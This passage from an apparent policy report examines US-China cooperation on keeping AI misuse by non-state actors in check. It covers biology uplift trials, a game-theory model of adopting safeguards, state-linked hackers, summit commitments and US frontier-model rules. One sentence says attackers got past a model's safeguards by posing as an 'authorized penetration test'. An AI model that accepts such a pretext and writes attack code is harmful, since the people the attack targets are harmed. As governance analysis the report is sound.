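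Better models have replaced the ones in the trial, which is a good reason not to be reassured by its results. Hong and colleagues also warn against using those results as a worst case. The release of better models does not show that they help, however. They probably help beginners more than the old ones did, since their advice is more accurate, but nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size that tests this.

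People with some scientific training may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that experts in related subjects could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. They have many of the practical skills that Active Site's participants lacked, so better advice could help them more.

### What have developers concluded?

AI companies tightened their safeguards before anyone had good laboratory evidence. Anthropic ran trials in which beginners planned how to acquire biological weapons with and without its models. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift from the models as notable, and say it was one factor in Anthropic's decision to apply AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards, to Claude Opus 4. The company activated these safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous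 enough to require them, though it had not established this. OpenAI took a similar precaution when it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025.

Those decisions rested largely on written work. In 2026 Anthropic tested biologists with PhDs on planning tasks. Those with AI scored well above those with only the internet, but even their best plans were not fully workable.

Reflection ran a small uplift trial that used another model, the open-weight Kimi K3, as the baseline for Beam. Reflection had only just begun laboratory trials in November 2026.

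Evidence from real use is limited. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped to develop biological weapons. These cases don't show whether a beginner could succeed, because the users were already scientists. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not claim these users intended harm. It also reports that the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, said in October that the outcome he feared had not yet occurred.

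In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking the US Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. The other signatories included scientists, national security officials and executives of companies that make DNA (Quartz, 2026). Their main claim, quoted in The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*, was that they saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, reported the letter under a less cautious headline, which claimed that AI was already "making it too easy" to create such weapons.

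The signatories know more than outsiders about what their unreleased models can do, so their concern deserves some weight. But their companies also stand to gain from a rule that falls on DNA suppliers instead of AI developers. The request is still sensible, because a chatbot can explain how to use a material but cannot supply it. MIT Technology Review reports that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

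The letter may also be useful in diplomacy. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* sees a "small but genuine possibility" that Washington and Beijing could agree on DNA screening or model safeguards, because neither wants a non-state actor to build a biological weapon.

### What result would settle the dispute?

The most useful evidence would come from repeating Active Site's trial with the best current models. Participants would need more than the four hours of AI practice given in 2025, and some should have laboratory training.

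In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If 6.6% of the internet group again finished, a fivefold uplift would bring the AI group to 33%, and 50 people in each group would normally be enough to detect the difference. Detecting a twofold uplift would take more than 300 in each.

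If people with AI finished several times as often as the internet group, it would be hard to keep relying on practical skill as a barrier. If they received accurate advice and still failed about as often as the internet group, in a trial large enough to detect a difference, the case for that barrier would be much stronger, because bad advice could no longer explain the failures.

Such trials are slow compared with AI progress. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends starting a new one about every six months. It says a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, is a bigger obstacle than money. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether these trials overstate or understate the effect in real life.

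Active Site finished its laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. Governments that waited for laboratory proof before agreeing on a rule would usually have results only for older models. So American and Chinese officials would have to decide how far to trust quicker tests of knowledge and planning.

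## Do the United States and China really want the same thing?

The United States and China have similar interests in preventing pandemics. If a terrorist used AI to start one, it would probably reach both countries, whichever country's model the terrorist had used. Their interests differ more on cyberattacks, because attackers can choose their victims and some of the most capable hackers work for governments.

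### The shared-interest argument

Kyle Chan and Zheng Lefeng both start from the fact that the United States and China are targets as well as suppliers. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from before the May 2026 Beijing summit, Chan adds that the two governments could act on this without broad trust and while still competing hard in AI.

Zheng adds that the rules could restrict third parties without restricting either state. For example, each government could require public models to refuse to write attack code while its own agencies kept an unrestricted version, so neither army would be weaker.

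Rival states have cooperated on shared risks before. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) mentions agreements between China and the United States to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. It also describes how the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Americans were safer if nobody could set off a Soviet weapon without permission.

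Chinese experts and media make the same case. Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* suggests that the rivals could come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers". Fred Teng, head of the America China Public Affairs Institute, calls cooperation "responsible self-protection" in Zhu's *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily. But it is easier to agree with this in public than to put safeguards in place.

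### Safety arbitrage

Neither country can protect itself alone, because an attacker refused by a strict model can turn to a lax one of similar ability. Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" when describing American and Chinese models. Zheng uses "security arbitrage" for the same behaviour across any number of countries, which is one reason he thinks a deal between two is not enough.

Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that hackers already favor Chinese models because the models are cheap and have weaker safeguards, and their developers do not report criminal use. Lee cites the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, which observed that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open-source models for reconnaissance and malware development. TeamT5's chief analyst said DeepSeek had "very low cyber guardrails".

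This is good evidence that attackers use lax models, but not that they choose them for being lax. If they chose DeepSeek for its price, they might have used it even if American models had no safeguards. The hackers TeamT5 described also had links to the Chinese state, so they are not the non-state actors that worry Chan.

### Safeguards as a game

A simple game can show when a shared interest is enough to produce cooperation. The numbers are invented for illustration.

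Each country decides whether to require its developers to adopt safeguards. Requiring them costs the country 3. If both countries require them, each still suffers harm of 2 because safeguards are imperfect. (Lee describes a July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government in which the attackers got past a model's safeguards by claiming to be running an "authorized penetration test".) If either country does not require them, attackers use its model and each country suffers harm of 10.

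So if both adopt safeguards, each gets −5. If neither does, each gets −10. If only one does, it loses 3 without any benefit and gets −13, while the other gets −10.

If Washington expects Beijing to adopt safeguards, it adopts them too, because its payoff is −5 with safeguards and −10 without. If it expects Beijing not to adopt them, it doesn't either, because its payoff is −13 with safeguards and −10 without. Beijing faces the same payoffs. It is therefore stable for both countries to adopt safeguards, and also for neither to, since neither country gains by changing course alone.

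Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though each can catch a hare alone. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses game theory to test AI models, also treats adopting safe practices as a stag hunt.

In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cheat, but each will hold back if it doubts the other. If Washington thinks Beijing will adopt safeguards with probability *p*, then adopting them gives Washington −5*p* − 13(1 − *p*) on average. That is better than the −10 it gets without them when *p* is above 3/8. So adopting safeguards can be Washington's better choice even if it thinks Beijing probably won't.

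### When it pays to be lax

Now suppose that when only one country is lax, it gains an amount *g* at the other's expense. It gets −10 + *g*, and the other gets −13 − *g*. If *g* is more than 5, being lax alone is better than the −5 from cooperating. Each country then does better without safeguards whatever the other does, so both end up with −10, although both would prefer −5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how *GT-HarmBench* classifies races to build more capable AI.

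| Case | Both adopt safeguards | Only one adopts them | Neither adopts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain from being lax alone | −5 each | −13 for the adopter, −10 for the other | −10 each |
| Gain of 6 from being lax alone | −5 each | −19 for the adopter, −4 for the other | −10 each |
| Unguarded third supplier, no gain | −13 each | −13 for the adopter, −10 for the other | −10 each |

Even a smaller *g* makes cooperation harder, because each side then needs more confidence that the other will adopt safeguards. The minimum probability is (3 + *g*)/8, so Washington must think Beijing at least 62.5% likely to adopt them if *g* is 2, and at least 87.5% likely if *g* is 4.

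Cooperation is still possible when *g* is above 5, because the two governments will face this choice many times. Suppose *g* is 10 and each side would respond to cheating by permanently dropping its own safeguards. A government that cheats gains 5 once and then loses 5 in every later round. Cooperation can last if each government gives the next round at least half as much weight as the current one and can tell when the other has cheated.

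Unguarded models could also come from a third supplier, either a developer in another country or anyone with a copy of an open-weight model. If these models are as good as the American and Chinese ones, the harm stays at 10 whatever the two countries do. Safeguards would then leave each country with −13 instead of −10, so they would not be worth adopting even if the two countries trusted each other completely. If a weaker third model left the harm at 6, mutual safeguards would give each country −9, which is slightly better than −10. Mutual safeguards are worth adopting only if they bring the harm below 7.

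The game is too pessimistic in at least one respect. It assumes that one lax country makes the other's safeguards useless, but some attackers will not find the best alternative model or know how to run it. If a country's own safeguards cut the harm it suffered from 10 to 6, it would adopt them alone and get −9 instead of −10. American companies have tightened their safeguards without waiting for China, which suggests that safeguards do some good alone or that they cost companies less than being blamed for an attack.

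The game gives both countries the same numbers, which may be too optimistic. A country that expected only 4 units of harm from unchecked misuse would not take on a burden of 3 to reduce that harm to 2. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, cites the two sides' different perceptions of risk as one reason not to treat AI as an arms-control problem, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

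### What determines the gain from being lax?

Nobody has measured *g*, but it depends partly on how many customers a less restricted model would win. Customers can switch more easily when models are similar, and China Daily cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models narrowed their benchmark gap with American rivals from about 15% early in 2026 to about 3% in October. But most customers never ask for anything dangerous, so the commercial part of *g* is probably small unless safeguards often block legitimate work, as they might for biologists and security testers.

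It also matters whether a country can push the harm onto its rival. *China's cyberscam crackdown pushed syndicates to target Americans* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that analysts think this has happened with online fraud. Beijing curbed scams against Chinese victims, and the criminal networks turned to people abroad. This could happen without Beijing intending it, because a government naturally puts its own citizens first and criminals go where it is easiest to make money.

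Third, it matters how much a country's spies depend on public models. An intelligence agency with its own unrestricted model loses little when the public version becomes stricter, which supports Zheng's view that the two states could limit third parties without limiting themselves. But the groups that TeamT5 watched were using public models, so strict safeguards would hinder them unless Beijing gave them an alternative.

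Governments could also change the numbers. If the United States shared a technique that cut China's cost of safeguards from 3 to 1, China would be tempted to go without them only if *g* passed 7. Sharing Permissive Action Links follows the same logic. Sharing is harder with AI because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, some safety techniques also make models perform better. The leading country may worry about helping its rival catch up.

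### Hackers who work for governments

The shared-interest argument depends on governments and non-state attackers being on opposite sides. In the Brookings essays, Qi Haotian argues that state and non-state networks overlap too much for promises between governments to be enough. He would also involve companies, laboratories and international organisations, as global public health does with its early-warning systems. Qi is writing mainly about who builds and distributes the technology, but a bigger problem for the shared-interest argument is that governments tolerate or hire some of the attackers.

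Russia has the best-known arrangement, which Bund (2025) describes in *Hand and Glove* as a social contract: criminals can work undisturbed if they leave Russian targets alone and do occasional jobs for the state. In 2009, American agents travelled to Moscow expecting to witness the arrest of Roman Seleznev, who stole credit card data on a large scale. Contacts in the FSB, the Russian security service that was supposed to be helping, tipped him off, and he stayed free until the Americans had him arrested in the Maldives in 2014. Chan wants Washington and Beijing to share information about people who misuse AI, but the Seleznev case shows how that could go wrong if one government is protecting the person the other has named.

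China relies more on contractors. Bund counts more than 100 companies that work for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals, including two police officers and employees of the company i-Soon, over intrusions allegedly directed by the state. In August 2026 the department seized internet domains used by QTFY, a contractor group. Uren (2026) reports in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that the group's customers included the ministry and the Chinese military, and that its alleged targets included hospitals and banks. QTFY also traded malware in freelance hacking networks, according to a press release from the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency. Most of this comes from American prosecutors and agencies, and Beijing denies such allegations.

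Some contractors also commit crimes for themselves, for example by installing ransomware on a network they broke into for the state. Under the usual definition of a non-state actor, the same person could be a state actor when breaking into the network and a non-state actor when installing the ransomware.

They also use the same tools. The latest allegation against China involves ARTEX, the free attack program that many criminals use. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) reports that American officials suspect hackers tied to China used it to break into several agencies' systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI.

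The United States has begun to use private hackers more openly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) announces a programme in which companies help the government disrupt foreign criminal groups. This is different from hiring companies to spy, and the programme forbids attacks on groups associated with a state. But CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* warns that establishing whether a group has such links could take months of intelligence work. If an American company attacked a Chinese gang that turned out to work for the ministry, Beijing might well treat it as an attack by the United States.

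Safeguards are still useful even if a developer can't tell spies from criminals, because a model that refuses to write an attack refuses everyone. The overlap between the two groups matters more for sharing information, which requires a government to name attackers it may be employing.

Beijing also has reasons to want more control over its contractors. In April 2020 a researcher at one of them, Sichuan Silence, used a previously unknown flaw to attack 81,000 firewalls and set off ransomware when the victims tried to remove the intrusion. Bund cites the US Treasury's finding that this could have made oil rigs malfunction and endangered their crews. Accidentally killing American oil workers would have brought China no obvious benefit.

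### Pandemics and cyberattacks

Contagious disease is the strongest example of a shared interest. Michael O'Hanlon worries in the Brookings essays that AI might help someone engineer a disease like COVID-19 or worse. Neither country could count on keeping such a disease out, so neither could push the harm onto the other by being lax. In the game, *g* would be close to zero apart from any commercial advantage, and the main problem would be reassurance.

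This doesn't hold for every biological or chemical weapon. A poison, or a bacterium that doesn't spread between people, could kill many people in one city and nobody abroad. Both governments would still have good reasons to oppose such attacks, since each faces its own terrorist threats, but an attack in one country would not necessarily harm the other.

Cyberattacks are much easier to aim. Ryuk, a ransomware program, checks a computer's language settings and deletes itself if the system seems to be Russian. Bund finds that only 3.6% of recorded cyber incidents originating in Russia had targets there. The share was about twice that for China, more than eight times as high for the United States and nearly 14 times as high for EU countries. These figures come from public reporting, which may miss many attacks inside Russia and China, so the real gap could be smaller. They still fit the idea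 that some governments can tolerate hackers who mostly hurt foreigners.

Cyberattacks sometimes spread beyond the attacker's control. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that left victims with no way to recover their files and damaged companies around the world, including some in Russia. An AI-assisted attack that spread like this, or brought down a bank on which the American and Chinese economies both relied, would be more like a pandemic, because it could harm both countries.

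Whether the two countries' interests align also depends on the kind of cyberattack. Both would like to stop gangs from locking hospital records, but neither wants to give up spying. Uren also describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that broke into American critical infrastructure to prepare for possible sabotage. A government preparing to sabotage a rival's power grid may still want to keep criminals out of it, but it has little reason to help make the grid secure.

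North Korea would be a difficult case. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Patricia Kim includes "rogue states" alongside terrorists among the actors that threaten both powers. By one estimate that Bund cites, North Korean hackers took about $3 billion between 2017 and 2023, much of it from cryptocurrency businesses, and some have looked for safe places to work in China. Washington treats the hackers as a serious threat, but Beijing has less reason to as long as their victims aren't Chinese.

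## What have the two governments agreed so far?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed in writing on three points about AI: humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the two governments should hold talks on AI, and they should set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. None of them mentions non-state actors or sets a rule for developers. Officials have gone further in interviews, above all in May 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models.

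The two governments rarely sign a common text. After a meeting, each usually publishes its own summary, called a readout. A point that appears in both readouts is fairly reliable evidence of what was agreed, more so than one official's remark in an interview, which may reflect only a hope or a misunderstanding.

### Geneva, Lima and Busan

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American team came from the National Security Council and the State Department, and a Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese team. According to the American readout, the United States raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The talks therefore covered misuse from the start, but the United States was worried at least partly about the Chinese state. In its readout, China objected to American restrictions on its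 AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI.

The two sides never held a second round of talks, probably because they wanted different things from the first. Washington wanted to discuss safety but would not bargain over its chip export controls, which Beijing badly wanted to change. They also had little time before the US election, which was less than six months away. The administration that took office in January 2025 did not resume the talks that year.

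Before Biden left office, he and Xi agreed on one point, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They affirmed it in Lima on 16 November 2024, and both governments' readouts included it. The promise requires little change from either side, since neither has shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles. A state could also keep the promise while using AI throughout its early-warning network, because a president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an incoming strike would still be making the decision.

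Xi and Donald Trump met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term, and mostly discussed trade. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo describes the main result as a pledge by each side not to take steps the other saw as a major escalation, especially over American chip controls and Chinese controls on rare earths. China's official account of the meeting listed AI, telecoms fraud and infectious disease among the promising areas for cooperation. The two leaders reached no agreement on AI in Busan, though the truce probably made the later talks easier to hold.

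### The Beijing summit and the protocol

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said in a television interview that the two countries would establish a protocol on AI safety. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent called the dialogue "wholesome" and said it was possible because the United States was "in the lead". The protocol was meant to keep non-state actors from obtaining the most powerful models. To do that, it would have to define which models those are and what developers must do to guard them.

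Anthropic's limited release of Mythos the month before seems to have helped. Lizzi Lee, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, writes that Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, or a pretext for denying the model to China. They later worried that American firms could build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Lee thinks this gave Beijing a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattack escalation and crisis communication. This worry differs somewhat from Bessent's because it is partly about what Americans might do with the models.

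The two governments described the result differently. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid* reports that China announced a dialogue on AI, without giving a date, and that Washington had issued no similar statement a week after the summit. Trump's remarks to reporters suggested that the leaders had said little about AI beyond working together on shared safety standards. The public record from May therefore contains a protocol, a dialogue and a mention of standards. These are quite different commitments, since a dialogue obliges the two sides only to meet.

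Trump also said that he had raised cyberattacks with Xi, and that Xi had brought up American attacks on China. "What they do, we do too," Trump told reporters. CSIS calls this a notable concession. The remark also suggests that the presidents discussed hacking by their own governments, which a protocol on non-state actors would not cover.

Both governments used the phrase "strategic stability" for their overall relationship, but they meant different things by it. Liu (2026) compares their readouts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*. Washington mostly wanted competition to be calm enough for trade deals. Beijing also wanted the United States to respect China's "core interests", above all on Taiwan, which the White House fact sheet did not mention. Beijing may therefore feel entitled to suspend the AI talks if it thinks Washington has broken the wider understanding.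 In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan.

### AI joins the trade talks in New York

The next official discussion of AI took place in New York on 20 September 2026, during trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent led the American one with Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later China's Commerce Ministry called the discussion the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva talks took place outside that mechanism.

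Bessent worked on an incident channel in meetings before the summit. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. An attack by a terrorist group could presumably qualify, and the wording would also cover a model that escaped its developer's control.

Diplomats and national security officials led the 2024 talks in Geneva, while tariff negotiators led the talks in New York. The tariff negotiators meet often (New York was their eighth round), so AI talks attached to their meetings are less likely to lapse for lack of a scheduled date. But they do not test AI models, and they may be tempted to withhold cooperation on AI safety to win concessions on tariffs or minerals.

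### The Washington summit

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published their statements as the visit ended. In the American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the new dialogue's entire public mandate is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The Chinese version in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* gives it the same task.

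An exchange of views is less than Bessent and Trump had talked about in May. Neither text calls for a protocol or a standard, names who will lead the dialogue, or mentions non-state actors. The mandate is broad enough for officials to discuss all of these things, but either government could avoid one of them without breaking its word.

The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," but the Chinese statement used "AI." So did *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The name matters little, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about other agreements that only the American side has reported.

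The two governments differed more over where the dialogue might lead. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

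Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave a fuller idea of what Beijing might want. Its article, Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cites someone involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations, who said that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The article then suggests three directions:

- a common way of classifying AI risks, including what counts as a "major risk" and as a serious loss of control
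- rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines, the information to share and consequences for failing to report
- a wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say

The first two are practical, and American officials could probably discuss them. The third is close to what Kratsios had ruled out, and it resembles the support China expressed in Geneva two years earlier for the United Nations. The article is a guide to Chinese thinking rather than an agreed agenda, but it suggests that the disagreement over global governance has continued after a change of American president.

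ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that, according to China's Foreign Ministry, the two countries also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum is separate from the AI dialogue, but whether or not it mentions AI, it could help if one side mistook an AI-assisted attack by criminals for an attack by the other.

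### "Minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen

On 10 November, a week before Trump's next meeting with Xi, Bessent set out what Washington expected from the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between them. He also expected them to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This was the most detailed agenda either government had given, and the part about testing is the closest to a shared standard. But these were American expectations, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these areas of work.

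Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he added that they had not gone into what "minimum" meant. The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

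These statements are compatible, since a president could reject broad regulation and still want to stop models from helping terrorists. But "minimum guardrails" could describe almost any rule, from a ban on releasing certain models to a promise that companies will keep doing what they already do. Trump had also said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. His Shenzhen remark may reflect a small change of mind, or it may just be a friendly description of a short conversation.

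The next day, Bessent reported a more definite result on the military use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing it in more than one way. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement.

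The differences between these versions would matter in a war. Some warships already have defences that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. Using them this way would break a rule covering "any" military decision but not one covering only major operations. The last version would allow a commander to approve an attack and then send out drones that choose their own targets, because a human was involved in launching the operation.

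If Beijing confirms it, the Shenzhen understanding would be wider than the one reached at Lima, because it would cover conventional forces. It may also be weaker, because the presidents at Lima spoke of human *control* over a decision, while Bessent spoke of human *involvement*, which could mean as little as one officer approving a plan. Xi had said in Washington that the technology must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), so the general idea should be acceptable to China. But Bessent's account came from a television interview, and a precise military commitment would need a text published by both governments.

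Neither the Lima statement nor Bessent's account limits what criminals or terrorists can do with AI. Their relevance to non-state actors is indirect. If commanders on both sides have to make the major decisions themselves, someone is more likely to ask whether an attack really came from the rival government.

### What became of the May protocol?

Officials seem to have made Bessent's protocol part of the dialogue, and its original purpose has become less prominent. The AI passages of the two September statements do not mention it. Bessent was behind both efforts, and his plan to exchange testing methods could serve the same purpose, since governments need tests to know which models are dangerous enough to guard. But the two countries could compare tests for years without requiring any developer to protect its model weights or check who its customers are.

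Each side has also moved to other concerns. The topics that Yuyuan Tantian listed for November are mainly about models escaping human control, which is malfunction rather than misuse. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for US laboratories to keep their lead, AsiaOne reports. In May he had described a joint effort to keep third parties away from powerful models, but by November he was presenting China's models as part of the threat. The two views are compatible, but the second gives Beijing much less reason to cooperate.

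The protocol could still return. Beijing is still concerned about Mythos, even though the September statements are short, and both governments have since had reason to worry about automated attacks. For now, the protocol is an idea that one senior American official described in public, with no published text or date.

### Did the November round take place?

There is no clear public sign that officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that work on the new dialogue had begun and that the two governments were setting up the direct channel, according to Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the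 next dialogue as set for November. No result from a later meeting was widely known by 5 December.

The two governments may differ on what counts as the next exchange. The White House had promised only that "the next exchange" would occur by November, and in September The Korea Times took this as a likely reference to the presidents' own meeting. Bessent also said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. If that meeting counts, the exchange took place and produced the remark about minimum guardrails and perhaps the military understanding. But Xinhua wrote of a "next round", which sounds more like a meeting of officials with an agenda. Such a meeting may have taken place privately, though both governments had reasons to publicise a success.

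A missed month would not end the AI dialogue. The presidents agreed in May to create the Board of Trade, and it held its first meeting only on 13 November, according to BigGo Finance, even though it had a concrete task, choosing goods for tariff cuts worth about $30 billion on each side. The AI dialogue has no comparable task yet, which is a greater weakness than the delay because officials with nothing specific to produce can easily postpone a meeting.

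Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could discuss AI, as they did at their other meetings in 2026, but the issues AsiaOne describes as left for Miami are mainly the tariff cuts and the future of the tariff truce. The United States, which is hosting the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports, so a G20 agreement on AI rules looks unlikely. A more realistic result would be a date for the next round of the dialogue, or a written version of what Bessent said about military decisions.

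The table sorts the AI commitments and the related military memorandum by how far each has progressed. "Announced" means officials have described something, but the two governments have not published matching texts. "Agreed in writing" means both governments have published the point. "Operating" means officials regularly use it, and nothing has clearly reached that stage.

| Item | First reported | Status | Public evidence |
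|---|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI in Geneva | May 2024 | Operated once, then lapsed | Separate readouts with different complaints |
| Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Agreed in writing | Both Lima readouts |
| Protocol to keep non-state actors from the most powerful models | May 2026 | Announced | Bessent's description |
| SI Dialogue (China's "AI Dialogue") | September 2026 | Agreed in writing | Both statements; officials discussed AI in New York just before, with no confirmed separate round since |
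| Incident channel | September 2026 | Agreed in writing | Both statements; still being set up on 10 November |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | September 2026 | Announced | China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would sign it |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | November 2026 | Announced | Bessent's speech |
| "Minimum guardrails" | November 2026 | Announced | Trump's interview, with no definition |
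| Human involvement in major military operations | November 2026 | Announced | Bessent's interview |

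## What rules does each country already apply to its own developers?

No joint rule binds American and Chinese developers, so for now they answer only to their own governments. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the assessment mostly covers the content of the chatbot's answers and includes little on hacking or weapons. The United States has more experience testing for hacking and weapons, but no federal law requires developers to submit to the tests. Even so, in June 2026 the US government temporarily forced one of the best American models off the market.

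### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. The order gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test how well a model can hack. The benchmark does not cover biological or chemical weapons. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

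A developer can ask the government whether its model will qualify. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can secure their systems. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which tend to patch their systems slowly, get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

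All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal website, argued that Trump could not have required a licence anyway without relying on an existing law or getting Congress to pass a new one.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used an existing law to apply export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the measure as barring "foreign nationals" from using Fable 5, because foreign adversaries or non-state actors might get around its safeguards. The whole public lost access, presumably because Anthropic had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

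Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only for a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for it. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is now voluntary in name only. The Center is liberal and often criticizes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, reached much the same conclusion.

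Companies now do have a strong reason to treat a government request as an order. But a licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the public has never seen the criteria for suspending a model. Two interventions in one month also don't show that the government would catch every dangerous model, or that it would treat rival companies alike.

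The rules of the voluntary scheme are secret too. CBS News reported that the administration had finished them by 3 August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) and had still not published them on 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, writes that by mid-October it was still unclear which models the rules covered and whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. The second uncertainty matters for the talks with China, because American officials would struggle to compare tests with Beijing if they could not disclose their own.

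### The American testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does much of the US government's unclassified testing of AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate their advanced models, but it cannot license a model or block a release.

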